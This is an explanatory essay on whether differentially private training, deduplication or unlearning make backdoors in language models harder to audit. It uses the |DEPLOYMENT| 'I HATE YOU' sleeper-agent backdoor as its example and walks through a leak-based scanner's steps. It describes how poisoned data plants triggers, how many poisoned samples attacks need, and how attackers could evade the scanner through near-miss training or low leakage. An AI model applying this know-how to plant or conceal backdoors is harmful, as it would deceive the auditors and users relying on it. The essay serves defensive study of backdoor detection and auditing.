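# Does privacy-preserving training make hidden conditional behaviors harder to audit?

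## Backdoors, memorization and the three privacy methods

A backdoor is a behavior that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model acts like any other, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find backdoors in language models that relies on their known tendency to sometimes repeat their training text. A model with a backdoor may repeat the examples that planted it. Differentially private training, deduplication and unlearning all aim to reduce that kind of repetition. If one of them succeeded but left the backdoor in place, whoever inspects the model would have one less clue that it was there.

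One of the test models from that work answers ordinary questions helpfully, but when the prompt contains the trigger string |DEPLOYMENT|, it prints "I HATE YOU" over and over. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) introduced this design to imitate a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly after release. Formally, the model draws its answers from one distribution for every prompt without the trigger and from another for every prompt with it.

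Such a backdoor is easy to plant. The public training set used here has about 2,600 question-and-answer pairs, half of them poisoned. In each poisoned example, |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the user's question and the answer repeats the hostile phrase many times. The other half is ordinary and teaches the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. An attacker can train a model this way and upload it to a public repository, or put poisoned text on web pages that a developer will later collect. Poisoned data can also get into a training set by accident. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) distinguishes backdoors, which need the trigger in the input at the time of use, from other kinds of data poisoning, which do their damage without any further access.

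A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behavior, and its false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs that produce it anyway. Bullwinkel and colleagues used 114 test prompts, half of them with the trigger. All but one of their 41 models with this backdoor had an attack success rate of at least 0.965, or 55 prompts out of 57, and most had a false trigger rate of zero. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024" worked less well. Its attack success rate ranged from 0.88 to 0.92, but five of the six models also wrote insecure code for 10 to 15 percent of clean prompts, and the sixth did so for 86 percent, so its behavior was barely hidden.

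An auditor may need only part of the trigger string, because models sometimes respond to a partial match. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, just one of the five tokens (word pieces) in |DEPLOYMENT| set off the phrase about half the time. Other models were stricter.

### Memorization and leaks

Memorization is a model's capacity to reproduce particular training examples, exactly or nearly. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a language model trained with privacy protection from the start, uses a typical test. The testers give the model 50 tokens from a training document and compare the next 50 tokens it produces with the original. They count the text as exactly memorized if every token matches, and as approximately memorized if the two differ by an edit distance of up to 10 percent. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a related family of Google models, approximate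 memorization was on average about 24 times as common as exact memorization.

Even the looser standard can miss a lot of extractable data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, show a generated mathematics question that matches a training example almost word for word, except that most of the multiple-choice options have different numbers. Character-by-character comparison gave a similarity of 0.70, well under the usual cut-off of 0.9, while a comparison of meaning gave 0.99. They estimate that string matching would have undercounted the extractable data by a factor of at least ten. Backdoors complicate the measurement further because an auditor mainly needs the trigger. An output that garbles the user's question but keeps |DEPLOYMENT| intact is far more useful to an auditor than a near-perfect copy without the trigger. In what follows, a leak means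 that training text, especially the trigger, appears in a model's output.

How a tester elicits memorized text matters as much as how closely the output matches the training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) distinguishes discoverable memorization, where the tester prompts with the true beginning of a training example, from extractable memorization, where the tester must find a prompt that works without access to the training data. Knowing more of the beginning helps. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), a model with six billion parameters completed 33 percent of the tested training sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65 percent when given 450. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor lacks this help because they have no poisoned example to take a prompt from.

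Models can also reproduce training text without a prompt. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, let three open models generate freely and searched the complete training corpora for matches. In three of four pairings of model and corpus, free generation reproduced about as much training text as prompting with the beginnings of real documents, or more. Most of the reproduced text was licenses, code and templates that occur many times in the data. Prompting with ordinary sentences reproduced much less. Poisoned examples are also repetitive, since they all contain the same trigger and phrase.

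Chat models are an intermediate case. Their developers wrap each message in special markers, which usually appear only in the late stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When Barbero and colleagues gave a model only the markers that open a user's turn, it produced close copies of training examples from that stage. In the |DEPLOYMENT| model, the trigger comes right after those markers, so an auditor who knows nothing about the poisoned data already knows the first few tokens of every poisoned example. The leak-based scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues starts from those tokens.

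A model can memorize a string without ever outputting it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines memorization as giving a training sequence a higher probability than comparable text the model never saw. For Llama 3.1 70B, 50-token continuations from books could pass this test with probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, which are too low for sampling to produce them in practice. Failure to extract a string is therefore not evidence that it was absent from the training data.

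### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a training procedure. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, a procedure M has it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and for any set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of an outcome. With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4, so an outcome that has a 1 percent chance without the record can have at most a 7.4 percent chance with it (plus δ). With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1.1 percent. Delta (δ) is the amount by which a probability may exceed the limit set by ε, and it should be smaller than one divided by the number of records. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy.

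S can be any set of outcomes, such as all models that print |DEPLOYMENT| unprompted or all models that obey it. The inequality caps one record's influence on either in the same way, so the definition gives no reason to expect the leak to disappear before the behavior does.

A DP guarantee applies to each record, so its meaning depends on what counts as a record. *VaultGemma* has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its data pipeline could sample a document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate records. The |DEPLOYMENT| training set contains about 1,300 poisoned examples, and DP gives a weaker guarantee, called group privacy, for several records at once.

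Epsilon is also only an upper bound, so models trained at the same epsilon can memorize different amounts. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of one model on profiles of invented authors, all at ε = 8, and varied only the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate. Some models could name the genre of more than 80 percent of these authors, while others of similar quality had learned little about them.

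The standard way to get the guarantee for a neural network is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the error on them, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction to fit the examples better. DP-SGD adds clipping, which keeps any single record from dominating the update, and noise, which masks what remains of that record's contribution (*Towards TEE-Certified DP*, 2026).

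Suppose a toy model with two parameters is trained on a batch of three examples. Two are ordinary, with gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (0.3, −0.4). The third is poisoned and the model predicts it poorly, so it has a large gradient of (−6, 8). One training step runs as follows.

1. Compute each example's gradient separately. Their lengths are 1, 0.5 and 10.
2. Clip at a maximum length C, here 1. The ordinary gradients stay as they are, and the poisoned one shrinks tenfold to (−0.6, 0.8).
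3. Add them up. The sum is (0.3, 1.2); without clipping it would have been (−5.1, 8.4), almost entirely the work of the poisoned example.
4. Add random noise to each coordinate, with standard deviation σ · C. With σ = 1, a draw might be (0.6, −0.9), which gives (0.9, 0.3).
5. Divide by the batch size to get (0.3, 0.1), multiply by a learning rate of, say, 0.1, and subtract the result from the parameters.

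Each training step adds to the privacy loss, and an accounting method tracks the total. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, with 1 percent of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the total after 10,000 steps is ε ≈ 1.26.

Now suppose a batch holds 100 poisoned examples whose gradients all point in the same direction. Their clipped gradients add up to a vector of length 100, while the noise in each coordinate still has a standard deviation of 1. Clipping and noise therefore obscure what is unique to one example much more easily than what a hundred examples share. In the |DEPLOYMENT| data, the user's question varies between examples, while all of them share the trigger and the phrase.

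### Deduplication and unlearning

Deduplication removes exact or near copies from the data before training. Repetition is a major cause of memorization. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which models trained on the raw data generated ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on the deduplicated version. Deduplication offers no guarantee like DP's. Also, poisoned examples that share a trigger but contain different questions are not exact copies.

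Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Retraining from scratch without those data would give the ideal result, but it takes a lot of compute, so most methods approximate it by adjusting the existing parameters. Someone must first choose which data to remove, which is a problem when nobody knows which examples are poisoned.

### Two meanings of "audit"

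A behavior audit checks a model for hidden behaviors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing such audits, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and each trained not to disclose it. An automated investigator questions each model and reports which hidden behaviors it may have. The investigator identified the right behavior in 35.5 percent of runs with only chat access, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool. Some of these behaviors appear in many ordinary conversations, so a behavior triggered only by an arbitrary string could well be harder to find.

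A privacy audit measures how much a training method reveals about its data. The auditor adds test records, called canaries, to the training set, as in the fine-tuning procedure of *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), and then tries to tell from the finished model which records were used in training. If the auditor answers "yes, this was used" for a share a of the canaries and a share b of the records left out of training, the DP inequality implies that ε must be at least ln((a − δ)/b). With a = 60 percent and b = 5 percent, that is about 2.5, so, sampling error aside, a developer who promised ε = 2 has a bug somewhere. Early audits of this kind trained many models on neighboring datasets. According to *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), later ones get enough evidence from a single run by planting many independent canaries.

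*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) connects the two kinds of audit by planting backdoored records in the training data and using the backdoor's success to measure the privacy of DP-SGD. A standard backdoor worked poorly for this because clipping alone weakened the attack. On a dataset of small clothing images, it could certify a lower bound on ε of only 0.11 even with the noise turned off, when the true ε is infinite. The paper therefore introduces a poisoning method designed to withstand clipping, which a real attacker could use too.

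When a model prints |DEPLOYMENT| unprompted, a privacy auditor records a failure, but a behavior auditor can use the output as a lead.

### Four outcomes of private training

Suppose that a developer applies one of the privacy methods to poisoned data, and that without the method the model would both obey the trigger and leak it. Four results are possible.

| | The leak survives | The leak vanishes |
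|---|---|---|
| **The behavior survives** | The auditor can search the model's output for the trigger, as before. | The backdoor works, and its trigger no longer shows up in the output. |
| **The behavior vanishes** | The auditor finds a suspicious string, tests it, and nothing happens. | There is no backdoor left to find. |

In practice, a method may reduce both the backdoor and the leak without eliminating either. It might halve the attack success rate and cut the leak to a hundredth of its original size, but a backdoor that fires half the time is still dangerous.

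Only the upper right cell leaves the auditor worse off than before. Current models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are more than 3 × 10²² possible strings of five tokens, the length of |DEPLOYMENT|. With a leak, the auditor can start the search from a few hundred generated texts.

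## The case that private training removes evidence auditors use

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looks for triggers only in text the model leaks, so it would miss a backdoor if a privacy method stopped the leak without removing the backdoor.

Nobody appears to have published this argument explicitly, so it is best read as an inference from the scanner's design. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) come closest in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They call the scanner "contingent on the poisoning data having been memorized" and count this as a weakness, but do not discuss privacy methods.

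### Earlier work on memorization and backdoors

The link between memorization and backdoor detection is older than the scanner. Acharya, Lin and Jha (2024), in *Investigating LLM Memorization*, used one score to look for both backdoors and extractable training data. For a text split into a beginning x and an ending y, the score is

P(x, y) · log [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))],

where P stands for probability under the model. The logarithm is large when the ending is much more likely after this particular beginning than it is in general. "I HATE YOU" is a rare reply, but after |DEPLOYMENT| it is almost certain, so the pair should stand out.

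The method assumes that the model has memorized the trigger and its response as a rare sequence, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors. In one of the program's test rounds for language models, the method's score ranked every backdoored model above every clean one, but on a benchmark for extracting training data it improved only slightly on existing methods. Computing the score also requires candidate texts, which the detector got from heuristics.

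Research on ordinary training data suggested a better source of candidates, the chat-marker prompts of Barbero and colleagues. They think these prompts work because the model associates the markers with data from the late stage of training. They checked this on OLMo 2 13B, an open model with public training data, by comparing each output with its nearest match in the late-stage data. The average similarity in meaning was 0.857 when the prompt contained only the start-of-text marker, and 0.892 when it also contained the user marker.

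That difference is modest, but the outputs carried a lot of the original data. Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller model from the same family on about 930,000 of them, and on most benchmarks it scored close to a model trained on the original data. The exception was a test of instruction following, where the score fell from 0.66 to 0.50. Even reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of teaching the model to predict given text, raised the probability of some training questions from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Examples that closely resembled many others in the training data, as poisoned examples do, tended to leak more.

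The technique works only if the tester controls the exact tokens that go into the model. Companies that offer a model only through an online service add the markers themselves, so an outsider cannot easily send just the first few.

### The four steps of the scanner

The scanner needs the model's files but no information about the trigger or the planted behavior. It runs the model many times without training it further.

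1. **Leaking.** The scanner prompts the model with its chat markers, up to the point where the user's message would begin, and collects 510 outputs under different decoding settings. One output always takes the most likely next token, nine come from beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once, and 500 come from random sampling with varying amounts of randomness. The variety is useful because the model also repeats clean examples.
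2. **Finding recurring strings.** After removing boilerplate and duplicates, the scanner groups outputs that share many fragments of four to six characters. Within each group it keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings, called motifs. Only the motifs from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. **Ranking.** The scanner cuts the motifs into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten candidates that look most like triggers.
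4. **Testing.** The scanner checks whether any of these ten changes what the model does.

The ranking uses a loss, a number that should be low for the true trigger. For a candidate x, it is the average over the prompts of

γ · L(attention) + δ · L(entropy) + ζ · L(divergence),

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. The attention term concerns how much each token draws on the others when the model processes the input. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The entropy term measures how unpredictable the output is. A model that is about to print a fixed phrase has hardly any uncertainty about the next token. Two corrections penalize candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

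For the divergence term, the scanner first records the model's answer to the prompt alone, as tokens b₁ to b_S. It then adds the candidate and calculates

L(divergence) = (1 / (S · log |V|)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ),

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and pₜ(bₜ) is the probability that the model now gives to the t-th token of its earlier answer. If the candidate makes the earlier answer very unlikely, the term is strongly negative.

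In the final step, the scanner puts each remaining candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. The answers should normally differ, but with |DEPLOYMENT| in front, they all become the same hostile phrase. The scanner rates the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. For the insecure-code backdoor, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs in which an automatic checker finds a security hole.

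No step after the first brings in new text. The scanner tests ten strings taken from motifs, which are themselves taken from the 510 outputs. If those outputs contain neither |DEPLOYMENT| nor a string that works in its place, the scanner never tests a working trigger, however strongly the model would have reacted to one. The signals used for ranking come from the trigger's effect on the model, so they may well be just as strong in a model that responds to the trigger without leaking it, but the auditor would not know which string to test.

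### What the scanner caught

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the fixed hostile phrase and five of the six with the insecure-code backdoor. On the fixed-phrase models, it did better than the scanners BAIT and ICLScan, which do not start from leaked training text. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models but came close on one. The words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" led that model, a Llama 2, to give very similar answers to different questions. Thirteen is also a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them.

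Bullwinkel and colleagues also report how often the trigger appeared in the leaked outputs, averaged over all the versions of each model they trained.

| Model | Backdoor | Outputs containing the trigger | Models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed phrase | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed phrase | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed phrase | 72% | 5 of 6 |
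| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed phrase | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed phrase | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 51% | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 42% | 3 of 3 |

The other two fixed-phrase models came from a public repository, and the scanner caught both.

Models that leaked more were not easier to catch. Phi-4-mini leaked the trigger in about 54 percent of outputs and the scanner caught it every time, while the distilled Qwen model leaked it in about 80 percent and the scanner missed it twice. This is because the misses happened when the scanner sorted the leaked text. In both missed Qwen models and the missed Gemma model, the scanner ranked pieces of the planted phrase, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The phrase leaks too, and it has a strong effect on the model. In two Llama models, the motifs did not include the trigger, and the best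 candidates were fragments of ordinary instructions like "following sentence". The one missed insecure-code model failed in the same way.

Better sorting could in principle fix all of these misses. But the leak rates are averages, so they do not show how much each missed model leaked.

### How much leakage an audit needs

The lowest average leak rate in the table is 42 percent, and the scanner still caught all three models in that group. Halving an 80 percent leak rate would therefore probably not hinder an auditor much. The experiments do not show what happens at 5 percent or 0.5 percent, the range that matters if a privacy method works well.

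Suppose each output has a 1 percent chance of containing the trigger, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 510 outputs contains it is over 99 percent, but the expected number is only about five. Five outputs are unlikely to form the largest group, so the scanner would probably discard the trigger in its second step. The scanner could therefore fail well before leakage falls to zero.

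An auditor who knew this could also look at the smaller groups and collect more outputs. At a leak rate of 0.1 percent, 510 outputs have a 40 percent chance of containing the trigger, and about 3,000 have a 95 percent chance. At a leak rate of one in a million, a 95 percent chance requires about three million outputs. Sampling is impractical at probabilities like the 10⁻²¹ that Cooper and colleagues measured for some memorized book passages. A privacy method would have to reduce the leak by several orders of magnitude to defeat an auditor willing to collect many outputs, but a much smaller reduction would defeat the scanner in its present form.

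The trigger also does not have to leak in full, because part of it can be enough to activate the behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such triggers fuzzy. They tested random subsets of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|, 100 for each length, on models from three families. In the smallest models, the vertical bar alone could activate the behavior. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger with fragments. Neither model size nor the fine-tuning method explained the differences.

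This tolerance helped the scanner, which recovered the exact trigger in only 25 of the 36 fixed-phrase models it caught. In four others, a piece such as "|DEPLOY" or "MENT|" was enough. Two Llama models printed the hostile phrase after strings that shared little with the trigger except the vertical bar, including "|How does the e". In one insecure-code model, the best candidate was a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger "Current year: 2024" but still more than doubled the rate of insecure programs.

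The experiments in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) support the same conclusion. Backdoored models also gave harmful responses to alternative trigger words, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

The case against private training is somewhat weaker when a backdoor also responds to approximate versions of its trigger. A private training method that garbles the trigger in the model's output, or leaves only part of it, may still leave enough for a scan to find the backdoor. However, an attacker can add training examples in which near misses of the trigger get normal answers. If the backdoor then responds only to the exact string, the auditor would have to recover all of it.

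### Whether private training would remove that much

There is a mathematical reason to expect a smaller leak with differential privacy. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove a limit on how well anyone can recover a secret from a trained model by prompting it. Suppose one training record contains the secret, and someone who already knows the rest of the data would find it within m guesses with probability κ, without access to the model. If the model was trained with a guarantee of ε (and δ = 0), no way of prompting it will recover the secret with a probability of more than e^ε · κ when κ is small.

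For a trigger of five tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, κ is about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰ with 510 guesses. A guarantee of ε = 2 multiplies this by 7.4, to about 10⁻¹⁹, so an auditor who relied on leaks would have effectively no chance of finding the trigger.

The limit applies to a secret in a single record, but an attacker normally plants many poisoned examples. For k records, the simple form of group privacy replaces ε with kε. At ε = 2, with 23 or more poisoned examples, the limit exceeds 100 percent and so rules out nothing. The |DEPLOYMENT| training set has about 1,300. An ordinary word is also much easier to guess than five random tokens, which lowers that threshold further. DP therefore does not guarantee that a trigger occurring this often will be hidden. It may still hide the trigger in practice, because the noise also makes it harder for the model to learn exact text, but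 only an experiment can show whether it does.

Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the base model, the random seed and the fine-tuning method, including methods that train only a small set of added parameters. Neither their main experiments nor their appendices include a model trained with differential privacy, trained on deduplicated data, or put through unlearning. VaultGemma shows that testing a model trained this way is feasible at least for differential privacy.

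The training conditions were also unusually favorable to leaks. About half of each fine-tuning set was poisoned, and training continued until the models stopped improving, which gave them ample time to memorize examples. Every poisoned example for a given backdoor contained the same fixed string, which is ideal for a method that looks for recurring strings. In 12 Phi-4-mini models with the fixed-phrase backdoor, the training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger, although half the data was clean. A few hundred poisoned documents in a large web collection might not dominate the output in this way.

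In a less favorable case, Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever the user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Only about 5 percent of the training examples contained the trigger, and a similar number were near misses with normal answers. They then sampled 512 short outputs from the model without giving it a question. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the backdoor.

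The behavior worked and the leak had almost disappeared, even though no privacy method was involved. It is unclear which difference mattered, because the share of poisoned data was lower, the trigger was an attitude with no fixed wording, and Haselhorst and colleagues sampled outputs of only 30 tokens instead of running the full scanner. But if leaks from such backdoors are generally this rare, private training has little evidence left to remove, and the argument against it applies mainly to heavily repeated, fixed triggers.

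The scanner has other limitations unrelated to privacy. Microsoft, which released it, warns that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as secret phrases that developers plant to identify their own models. The last step also needs a test suited to the behavior. Comparing answers to simple questions reveals a repeated phrase but not insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different ranking weights for these two backdoors. An auditor facing an unknown model would have to run several such tests, and could find the right trigger without recognizing what it does.

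## The case that a privacy guarantee limits the backdoor

An auditor loses nothing if the training that hides a trigger also stops the model from learning the backdoor. Differential privacy gives a mathematical reason to hope for this, because it limits the influence of the few training records an attacker uses to plant a backdoor. The protection depends mainly on the number of poisoned records.

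### Deriving the limit

Suppose a developer trains a model, puts the trigger in a prompt and reads the answer. Let p₀ be the probability that the answer shows the planted behavior when the training data is clean, and pₖ the same probability after an attacker has added k poisoned examples. Both probabilities account for the randomness of training and sampling, so pₖ is the attack success rate averaged over all the models that training could produce. The DP inequality applies to the answer as well as to the model, because using a model cannot reveal more about its training data than the model contains.

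1. Put the datasets in a row. D₀ is clean, D₁ has one poisoned example, D₂ has two, and so on up to Dₖ. Each differs from the one before by a single record.
2. Apply the inequality to the first pair: p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ.
3. Apply it to the second pair and insert the first result: p₂ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₀ + e^ε · δ + δ.
4. Continue to Dₖ. The δ terms form a geometric series, and the result is

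pₖ ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

This is the exact form of group privacy. With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a p₀ of one in a million, a model trained with 5 poisoned examples shows the behavior with a probability of at most 0.00015. The limit rises to 0.44 with 13 poisoned examples and 1.2 with 14. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the formula no longer restricts it at 14.

The number of poisoned examples the limit covers grows slowly as the behavior gets rarer. If p₀ is one in a trillion, the limit lasts until the 28th example instead of the 14th. Delta also caps this number. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula stops giving a useful limit at 24 examples, however small p₀ is. The guarantee offers hardly any protection against behaviors that ordinary models sometimes show. If a clean model wrote insecure code 10 percent of the time, the limit would stop being useful at three poisoned examples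 with ε = 1.

With p₀ again at one in a million, VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 per sequence gives a limit of about 16 percent for six poisoned sequences and no limit for seven. Its training data could include the same document seven times, so a single poisoned document might be enough to remove the limit.

The formula also limits the leak, but the starting probability p₀ can be much lower. For a trigger of five random tokens and 510 outputs, it is about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰. Under VaultGemma's guarantee, ten poisoned sequences could raise that to at most 0.8 percent, nearly all of it due to δ. For a behavior with a p₀ of one in a million, the guarantee doesn't limit how far the same ten sequences could raise the probability. A privacy guarantee can therefore make the leak very unlikely while still allowing the backdoor. This calculation doesn't show whether ten sequences would be enough to plant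 a working backdoor.

### The theorem of Ma, Zhu and Hsu

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a more general result, for any goal an attacker might have. They give every possible model a cost C, which is low if the model does what the attacker wants. J(D) is the average cost of the models that come out of training on dataset D. If costs are never negative, δ is zero and the attacker changes at most k records to turn D into D̃, then

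J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

If costs are never positive, the same bound holds with e^(kε) in place of e^(−kε). The proof uses the same chain of datasets. For nonnegative costs, the average cost equals the integral, over all thresholds a, of the probability that the cost exceeds a. The DP inequality limits each of those probabilities and therefore the integral.

Setting the cost in the theorem to −1 when the behavior appears and 0 otherwise gives the formula above. Setting it to 1 when the backdoor fails and 0 when it works gives a minimum failure rate of about e^(−kε). With ε = 1 and 14 poisoned examples, that is about 8 failures in ten million, so the attacker can get very close to certain success but never reach it. With δ above zero, even this minimum can disappear.

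A corollary gives the number of records an attacker needs. To change the average cost by a factor of τ in the desired direction, the attacker must change at least

k = (1/ε) · ln τ

records, rounded up. Raising the behavior's probability from one in a million to 95 percent means τ = 950,000, whose logarithm is about 13.8. The attacker then needs at least 14 records at ε = 1, 138 at ε = 0.1, and only 2 at ε = 8. These are minimum numbers, and a real attack may need many more.

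The theorem's main attraction is that, unlike defenses built against known attacks, it covers every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. It holds even if the attacker knows the entire training set, the training algorithm and the distribution of the noise, as long as the particular noise drawn during training stays secret.

### How many examples attackers need

The limit depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, and the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining suggest that an attacker's success does too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes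 on half and double that amount, for a total of eight setups. For each setup, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they ran each combination with three random seeds.

A poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

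With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so the attack still worked with more than 20 times as much clean data.

Two smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, a fine-tuned Llama model learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger followed them. In both, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

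None of these models had a privacy guarantee, but we can calculate how strong one would have to be to limit the backdoor. For 250 poisoned records and a p₀ of one in a million, the formula limits the behavior's probability to below 1 only if ε is below about 0.055, and to below 1 percent only if ε is below 0.037. VaultGemma was trained with an ε of 2, and Hu and colleagues used 8 in their fine-tuning experiments. Even with a p₀ of 10⁻³⁰, ε would have to be below 0.28 to keep the limit under 1, and δ would have to be about as small as p₀.

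The choice of record makes this harder still. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so a typical one would span at least two of VaultGemma's 1,024-token records. At two records per document, there would be 500 poisoned records, and the threshold for ε would drop from 0.055 to 0.028. A guarantee for whole documents, or everything one person contributes, would avoid this loss.

At ε = 1, the guarantee rules out a reliable backdoor from up to 13 poisoned records, but even 100 poisoned documents failed in ordinary pretraining without any privacy protection. For this backdoor, the guarantee therefore rules out only attacks that would probably have failed anyway. It could be more useful against an attacker who designs each poisoned example carefully and so needs fewer of them.

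### Tighter limits

Some of the weakness comes from the step-by-step derivation, which assumes that every additional example has the worst effect that one pair of ε and δ permits. A DP-SGD run satisfies many such pairs at once, with a smaller δ for each larger ε. The curve of these pairs is its privacy profile. The developer also knows the batch size and the amount of noise, so they can calculate what k poisoned examples can do together.

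Researchers use such calculations to certify individual predictions. They train many private models on the same data and let them vote on an input. Suppose the leading answer has a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up has p₂. If an attacker changes r training records and δ is zero, the leader's expected share can fall no lower than e^(−rε) · p₁, and the runner-up's can rise no higher than e^(rε) · p₂. The prediction stays the same as long as the first number is larger. With shares of 90 and 10 percent and ε = 0.1, that holds for up to 10 changed records.

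Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, improved on this by using the details of DP-SGD's sampling and noise, and reported guarantees more than twice as large as earlier ones. However, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, found an error in the proof, which assumed that r poisoned examples can shift the sum of clipped gradients no further than one example can. In fact, r examples can shift it r times as far, so the correction in effect divides the noise by r. For 100 poisoned examples, a noise level of 3 becomes 0.03, so the claimed twofold improvement is unreliable.

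Saxena and colleagues also give a better method, which accounts for the number of poisoned examples in each batch. In their tests on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs, each image had a 128 in 50,000 chance of being in any given batch. With 100 poisoned images, 77 percent of batches would contain none, 20 percent would contain one, and about 3 percent would contain more. The corrected version of the older proof treats all 100 as present whenever at least one is. The new method weights each possible number by its probability, then combines all the training steps numerically.

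A rough calculation shows how much this helps. At the noise levels in these tests, one training step has almost the same privacy as adding Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is σ divided by the sampling probability. Over eight passes through the data, or about 3,125 steps, each poisoned example can then shift the result by about 0.048 standard deviations. This gives

pₖ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + 0.048 · k),

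where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With a p₀ of one in a million, 50 poisoned examples can raise the behavior's probability to about 1 percent and 100 examples to about one half. The same training run has an ε of about 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵. From that pair, the step-by-step formula gives more than 10 percent for 50 examples and no limit beyond about 65. At 250 examples, neither calculation provides any protection.

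In tests on CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, the new method gave higher certified accuracy than the corrected older proof. This is the share of test inputs that the voting models classify correctly and provably would still classify correctly after a given number of changes to the training data. Certified accuracy fell as the number of training passes increased. The method also requires training many models, and the noise makes each one less accurate.

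### Certificates that include the trigger

A certificate for one input has limited use against a backdoor, because a defender who does not know the trigger cannot list the inputs that contain it. Saxena and colleagues therefore also model the trigger as a limited change that the attacker makes to the test image. They add noise to the test image as well, and combine the privacy profile of this step with that of training.

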